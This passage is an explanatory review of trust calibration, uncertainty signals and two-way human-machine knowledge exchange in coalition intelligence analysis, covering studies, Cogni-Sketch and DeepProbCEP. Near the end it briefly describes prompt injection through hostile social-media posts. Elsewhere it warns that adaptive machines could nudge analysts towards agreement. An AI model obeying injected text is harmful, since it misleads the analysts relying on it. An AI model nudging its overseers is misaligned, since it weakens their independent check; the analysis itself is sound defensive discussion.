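Suppose the (8, 0) opinion comes from a partner's classifier that the analyst trusts at 0.8. Belief falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the lost 0.16 is added to uncertainty, which rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The expected probability falls less, from 0.90 to 0.82. Discounting the source adds no evidence that the vehicle is of the other class.

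Škorić and colleagues criticise this rule because it has no natural meaning in terms of evidence. The discounted opinion is equivalent to about 3.6 pieces of evidence, less than half of the original 8. At this level of trust, the analyst could never count the partner's evidence as more than 8 pieces, even if it were unlimited. Škorić and colleagues propose scaling the evidence itself, so a weight of 0.8 would leave 6.4 pieces, a belief of 0.76 and an uncertainty of 0.24.

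The better rule depends on the reason for the doubt. If the partner's classifier may be worthless, more output from it should not reassure anyone, so a ceiling makes sense. If it is sound but somewhat noisy, scaling the evidence seems fairer. Both rules need someone to supply the 0.8, and in a newly formed coalition there may be nobody with enough experience of the service to justify that number, which is the problem discounting was supposed to help with.

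### How people respond to the signals

Even accurate signals fail if people misuse them. Tomsett and colleagues discuss automation bias, where people accept a computer's output in place of their own judgement, and the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, where people reject an algorithm that performs better than humans do. Earlier research had found that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same errors.

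Automation bias can be severe. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI almost stopped admitting ignorance, even though its advice was usually wrong. When they were not paid for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people without the AI. Paying them for accuracy reduced the effect but did not remove it. The same effect would be a problem in the vehicle example, where the analyst must be willing to leave a vehicle unidentified.

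In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Their own experiment suggests that training may help. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The public made almost no distinction. But the researchers assigned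 correct and incorrect advice at random under both descriptions, so the cadets could not benefit from responding to the claim of reliability.

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) tested uncertainty more directly in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, which cites the 2020 article. They showed 64 civilians and 65 military participants videos of a house search in which a drone gave advice, some of it wrong. Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated how certain it was. Stating uncertainty also reduced the loss of trust after an error, but only among civilians. The study measured trust, not decisions, so it cannot show whether participants relied on the drone more wisely.

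The form of the message matters too, because people reason poorly with probabilities and often neglect base rates (how common something was to begin with). Frequencies such as "8 out of 10 cases like this" can help. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening study in which this format helped people adjust their reliance on a model. The format suits the half-hidden vehicle better than the one with new camouflage, which has no similar past cases to count.

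In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory identify a further problem, concluding from earlier studies that trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability. They also say that measures of confidence, a main part of the 2020 proposal that the laboratory helped to sponsor, still need improvement.

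### Experiments on reliance

Preece returned to the question after the alliance ended, when he and Braines co-authored *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict features that people can name, such as "plaque" or "scale" on skin, and then use them to predict a diagnosis. A user can change a feature and see whether the diagnosis changes, which is called an intervention.

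In their first study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images with a model that was right on 70 per cent of them. Participants agreed with the model's first answer 66 per cent of the time when they intervened and 82 per cent when they did not. The paper presents this as a sign that interventions helped to calibrate trust, but participants may instead have intervened when they already doubted the answer. Agreeing with a model as often as it is right is also not enough for calibration, because a participant could still agree with its wrong answers. Accuracy was almost the same with and without interventions, at 78.6 and 78.0 per cent.

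The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of blackjack, the first without AI. They used either a strong model, which chose the best move 98.9 per cent of the time in testing, or a weak one, which did so 81.3 per cent of the time. Seeing the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised players' accuracy from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with the strong model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with the weak one. Interventions increased agreement with the models from 77 to 87 per cent but did not significantly improve accuracy.

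People using the strong model agreed with it only about 80 per cent of the time and would have done better by following it more. Furby and colleagues' warning that interventions can produce over-trust therefore fits this group poorly. The benefit of showing concepts is the most promising result, though its p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, one of several in the study.

Other experiments also find that explanations change how much people rely on AI more readily than they improve people's judgement about when to rely on it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an assistant that explained a model in conversation increased over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed the AI more often when its advice was more detailed and came with explanations, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Their "appropriate reliance", the share of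 cases in which they followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, still rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, because the AI was right 75 per cent of the time and accepting all its advice would have scored 75 per cent.

Results for uncertainty displays are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's certainty significantly improved people's reliance, while written explanations did not. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that uncertainty displays did not improve accuracy when 192 people answered difficult medical questions with a language model's help. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more, whether or not it was right. Showing uncertainty for each step of the model's reasoning reduced the share who clicked on the sources from 56 to 32 per cent. The model's estimates were often overconfident, so these people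 were checking less because of unreliable information.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the 2020 proposal in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment came with a saliency map to explain it and a reliability score, which showed how closely the image resembled the training data and so could warn participants that a case was unfamiliar. Some cases resembled the example of the vehicle with new camouflage. In one, the model's melanoma score was 98 out of 100, but its reliability score was only 11.

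Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over 15 cases. Seeing examples of good and bad predictions beforehand made little difference, and a warning that small changes to an image could alter the result had inconsistent effects. But the participants were members of the public, and an analyst who knows the subject might use the same panel better. Ventura and colleagues gave everyone both signals, so their study cannot show how people would have judged the cases with only one or neither.

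## Human-machine teaming: systems that analysts can question and instruct

An analyst who learns from an explanation that a classifier is wrong can ignore that output, but the classifier may make the same mistake on the next image. Preece and his colleagues wanted the analyst to be able to give the system the information it lacked. In what they called human-agent knowledge fusion, the machine explains its outputs to the person, and the person gives the machine new facts or rules. Braines, Preece and Harborne set out the idea in 2018, and Braines led much of the later work.

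In *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, Braines, Cerutti and colleagues (2020), including Preece, expected that people would become more confident when the machine explained itself, and that the machine would perform better when people told it things. Increasing confidence is an odd goal given that they had just argued for calibrated trust, and elsewhere in the paper they do ask for calibration.

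### Telling, retraining and correcting

In one of their examples, a British camera watches a nightclub and software labels the activities it sees. The software learned from a general collection of videos of human activity, and it keeps reporting shot-putting and hammer-throwing. The user could respond in three ways:

- **Correct the output.** The user changes the label on one clip. The next clip gets the same wrong label.
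- **Retrain the network.** Someone collects and labels footage from the nightclub, and training adjusts the network's weights. Braines and colleagues accept that a custom model would work better, but a fast-moving operation rarely allows the time.
- **Tell the system.** The user marks the two activities as "regular" for this camera, and later stages of the system ignore them from then on. The network itself doesn't change.

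Tellability is the capacity for the third response. This response is quick because it works around the network's faults without fixing them. The software still mistakes something in the club, presumably dancing, for athletics, and the rule only hides the error. If someone actually swung or threw a heavy object, the software might well label it a hammer throw, and the rule would suppress an important report.

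Users can also define events that the system has no name for. In a second example, a user defines the explosion of a home-made bomb by dragging sounds such as "explosion" and "siren" onto a screen, marking which of them start and end the event, and setting limits on time and place. The software translates this definition into ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, so the user writes no code. Partners can share the definition.

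### Three kinds of agent

The 2019 paper by Preece and Cerutti divides team members into humans, symbolic AI and subsymbolic AI. In the traditional design these form a hierarchy in which people deal with the symbolic system, which in turn draws on neural networks. The paper replaces the hierarchy with a triangle in which each kind of agent can exchange information with the other two. A neural network can give a person explanations directly, logical rules can help a neural network with its task, and people can help either kind of AI.

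The triangle needs capabilities that ordinary software lacks. Neural networks have to pass on their uncertainty along with their labels, and symbolic programs have to learn from data how reliable their causal links are. Both have to adapt to the people they work with, but the paper suggests that a machine that learns enough about someone could nudge their behaviour "in specific directions". An analyst nudged towards agreeing with the system is no longer an independent check on it.

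The paper lists data handling as a strength of machines, and perception, creativity, and cultural and background knowledge as strengths of humans. This division comes from work that Crouser and Chang published in 2012. They based the list of human strengths on what machines could do at the time, so it was likely to become outdated.

In 2026, machines still have the advantage with large volumes of data, but the list of human strengths has become less accurate. Language models have broader background knowledge than any single analyst, including a good deal about the customs that people have written about. They also interpret pictures and speech and produce original work.

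AI systems cannot use information that nobody has recorded or given them. A patrol, for example, may have learned this morning that a particular market is holding a ritual dance. The case for tellability therefore now depends less on general human abilities and more on what one person at the scene happens to know.

### An unmanned headquarters

Preece and Cerutti imagine a larger-scale division of labour, elaborating a scenario from *DAIS-ITA Scenario* (White, Pierson and colleagues, 2019). An army deploys one headquarters with human staff and a second, unmanned one further forward, where the threat is high. Software agents called "virtual staff officers" run the forward headquarters, using information from crewed and autonomous sensors, and work with the human staff at the other. This is meant to reduce the size of the headquarters, the staff's workload and the danger to them, while a human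 makes the "key final decisions".

That safeguard is weaker than it sounds. White and colleagues expect enemy action against sensors and devices, and heavy competition for the radio spectrum, so the human staff could lose contact with the forward post when it needs a decision. Preece and Cerutti do not specify whether the virtual officers should then wait, which could lead to deaths, or proceed without a human in the loop. Even with a good connection, the software selects which reports and options reach the person, so a commander given three options decides without seeing what was left out.

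### Four services in Anglova

Braines's (2024) doctoral thesis at Cardiff, *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion*, describes the fullest demonstration of the two-way exchange, set in Anglova, a fictional city from a NATO scenario. The analyst uses Cogni-Sketch, a program that looks like a mind map. People and software both add items to a shared canvas and link them. A palette at the side holds the available item types, such as events, explanations and uncertainties. A knowledge graph, a network of facts that software can also read, underlies the canvas.

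The story concerns growing threats to, and attacks on, a community called the Capulets.

1. **A camera service reports a shooting.** An "active shooter" event appears on the canvas. Linked to it are the video, with highlighting on the gunman's arm, and a picture of the soundtrack with the gunshots marked. The analyst also sees a rating, "Likely, some confidence". The local authorities run the camera and the analyst is British, so Cogni-Sketch has discounted the report to 80 per cent. It displays both the original and the reduced belief, with the reason for the difference.
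2. **The analyst adds a rule.** The analyst suspects that violence is escalating, and there is no time or data to train a network to recognise that. A new item on the canvas holds a rule connecting threats with attacks. Once the analyst links it to the service that monitors the overall situation, the rule is live.
3. **A social-media service reports a threat.** The message appears with the threatening words in red. The rule now applies, and the monitoring service creates a new item, "Violence in Anglova City", with links to the threat and the shooting. It rates this situation "Likely, with low confidence".
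4. **An audio service reports an explosion.** The rating is "Very likely, certain", and the analyst can play the recording. Because the explosion was close to the other events in time and place, the system links it to the same situation and raises its confidence.

The demonstration shows how telling a system something differs from retraining it. After step 2, the system could recognise a pattern it could not recognise before, although none of the four services had been retrained. The analyst can also follow the links from the situation back to the evidence.

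However, the rule in step 2 was Python code. Braines writes that an operator who maintains the services would probably make such a change, and that the pilot could not generate code from a plainer statement. The person who senses that violence is escalating may therefore need someone else to write the rule, which adds a delay and a chance of misunderstanding.

A more basic worry is that the rule encodes the analyst's suspicion. An analyst who expects escalation tells the system to treat a threat and an attack as related, and the system then reports a growing situation with rising confidence. Some of that confidence comes from the rule rather than the evidence. The canvas would look much the same if the shooting was a robbery and the explosion a gas leak.

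The 80 per cent discount has a similar weakness, in that Cogni-Sketch applied it because of the service's nationality, without any record of how often that camera had been right.

### Training a network through a rule

The Anglova rule used labels that the services already produced. DeepProbCEP uses rules to help train the network that produces the labels. CEP stands for complex event processing, which means detecting events made up of simpler ones.

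Suppose an explosion sound lasting at least two seconds signals an attack. Training then works as follows:

1. The software cuts a recording into one-second segments, and a neural network gives the probability that each segment contains an explosion.
2. A logic program applies the rule. It looks for two explosion segments in a row and calculates the probability of an attack.
3. Training compares that result with the correct answer for the recording, then passes the error back through the rule to adjust the network's weights.

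In an invented example, the network gives the two segments of a two-second recording probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. If the two judgements are independent, the probability of an attack is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the recording was of an attack, training raises both numbers, especially the 0.4, because a change in the lower number has more effect on the product. The network learns that the second segment was probably an explosion, although nobody labelled that segment.

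The same arithmetic can also introduce errors. If there was no attack, training lowers both numbers, even if the first segment contained a real one-second bang. The answer for the whole recording does not show which segment was wrong, so the network needs varied examples to learn to tell them apart. A bad rule does more harm. If real attacks often involve a single short blast, the rule will train the network to detect two seconds of explosion when there was only one.

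Once the network recognises explosions, an analyst can change the rule from two seconds to three without retraining the network. To add a rule about drones, the analyst first needs a network that can recognise the sound of one.

DAIS ITA's final report states that these techniques trained the best-performing model three to four times faster than "pure" deep learning, with up to 100 times less annotated data. It cites a paper by Vilamala and colleagues and one by Xing and colleagues on Neuroplex, a related system that learns to detect complex events using human knowledge. But it does not specify which system, dataset or rival network either figure refers to.

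The direction of the result is believable because a network given the two-second rule does not have to learn it from examples, and labelling a whole recording takes less work than labelling every second of it. The size of the saving is harder to generalise from, because it must depend on how well people can describe the pattern in advance. It is harder to write a rule for "a crowd about to turn violent" than for "an explosion lasting two seconds".

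Such figures vary widely. According to another entry in the final report, a system called NSL, from Imperial College London and partners, needs 1,000 to 10,000 times less training data than pure deep learning. NSL uses networks already trained to recognise features, so the comparison may leave out the data used to train them.

The alliance rated the event-detection work at technology readiness level 3 to 4 out of 9. It described another system, rated level 4, as validated in the laboratory and ready for testing in a real environment. The researchers had shown that the detector could process video and audio on small devices of the kind found at the edge of a network.

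### Who tried it

Braines ran the Anglova demonstration himself, using data that the team had prepared in advance and fed in as if it were live. Cogni-Sketch accepted every contribution from the services automatically, although in real use the analyst might want to review them first. Braines made no formal assessment of the results. He later connected a live webcam to check that the approach also worked in real time.

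Preece also co-wrote *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020), which presents a map-based display. The display served as the front end for two demonstrations that used more realistic material, including real video and sound from live exercises. Experiments with human participants were still being planned.

A professional analyst who gathers intelligence from public sources used Cogni-Sketch on a real investigation over three months. The analyst worked with it on 19 days, usually for about 20 minutes but sometimes for up to four hours, and created 201 items and 235 links. The analyst also added nine new types of item to the palette, including markers for open questions. Informal feedback was positive, especially about the freedom to arrange information spatially. The analyst kept copying material into PowerPoint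 to explain it, so Braines added a storytelling feature.

This is good evidence that an analyst will voluntarily put knowledge into such a system, but poor evidence for the two-way exchange, because the analyst made little use of machine services beyond simple tools for processing text and converting PDFs.

A later experiment had the same gap. Its twelve participants all came from IBM or the Cardiff institute that Preece co-directed, and had little or no experience of intelligence work. Each spent two hours investigating tweets about face masks from July 2021. They had to explain a sudden rise in discussion on 5 July and trace its causes through the rest of the month. All twelve built a graph and wrote at least one summary. They gave Cogni-Sketch an average usability score of 72.1 out of 100, where 68 is typical, though one participant gave it 45.

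Braines did not score the answers for accuracy or compare Cogni-Sketch with another tool. The software helped with searching, charts and sentiment scores, but no independent machine agents took part.

In 2020 Braines and colleagues planned two exercises, one with a large online group and one with experts such as intelligence analysts, to test whether explaining and telling improve decisions. The thesis reports no such result and leaves direct tests of improved performance to future work.

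### After the alliance

The final report states that several of the alliance's outputs were "already transitioning" into more advanced civil and military programmes, but does not name them there. Its entry on Cogni-Sketch lists testing with different teams as the next step. IBM released the program as open-source software in March 2022. IBM Research and Cardiff used it in several other projects, according to Braines, but they are its makers, so this does not amount to adoption by a defence user.

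Preece continued to work on how people can change a model's conclusions. In 2025, he studied concept bottleneck models with Furby and Braines. Intervening in these models is closer to correcting an output than to telling the model something, because each change applies only to the current case.

Language models have since made telling much easier. Braines had largely finished his research before they became widely available, but his thesis ends with ideas for using them. One is to include relevant parts of the knowledge graph in a model's prompt, so that it can draw on what the analyst has recorded. Another is to have a model read documents and propose a palette for a new subject. A current model can also write code like the Python rule in Anglova from a sentence in plain English, or simply follow the sentence as an instruction.

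Code applies the same test to every report, and a colleague can read or delete the code. A language model interprets an instruction again for each report, so it may connect one threat to the shooting and miss the next.

Direct instruction also gives adversaries an opening. A model that monitors social media receives both posts and the analyst's instructions as text, so someone can write a hostile post that the model mistakes for an instruction. The classifier in Anglova could not be instructed this way, although it could misjudge a post. It would be safer for the model to draft a formal rule and for the analyst to approve it, perhaps after running it on past events to see what it would have flagged.

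Cardiff is also doing newer work on AI for intelligence analysts. Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis* (2025) announced AiTASHA, a £1.2 million project with the universities of Warwick, Southampton and Dundee and the Alan Turing Institute. Jon Gillard, a professor of statistics and data science, leads Cardiff's part. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funds the project, and the researchers are working with government defence and security partners.

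AiTASHA's tools are meant to recommend to analysts which existing data to review first and which new data to collect. Much as Preece and his colleagues did, the researchers want tools that are explainable and that complement analysts instead of replacing them. A wrong ranking is harder for analysts to challenge than a wrong label, because a report that the software ranks near the bottom may never reach anyone who could notice the mistake.
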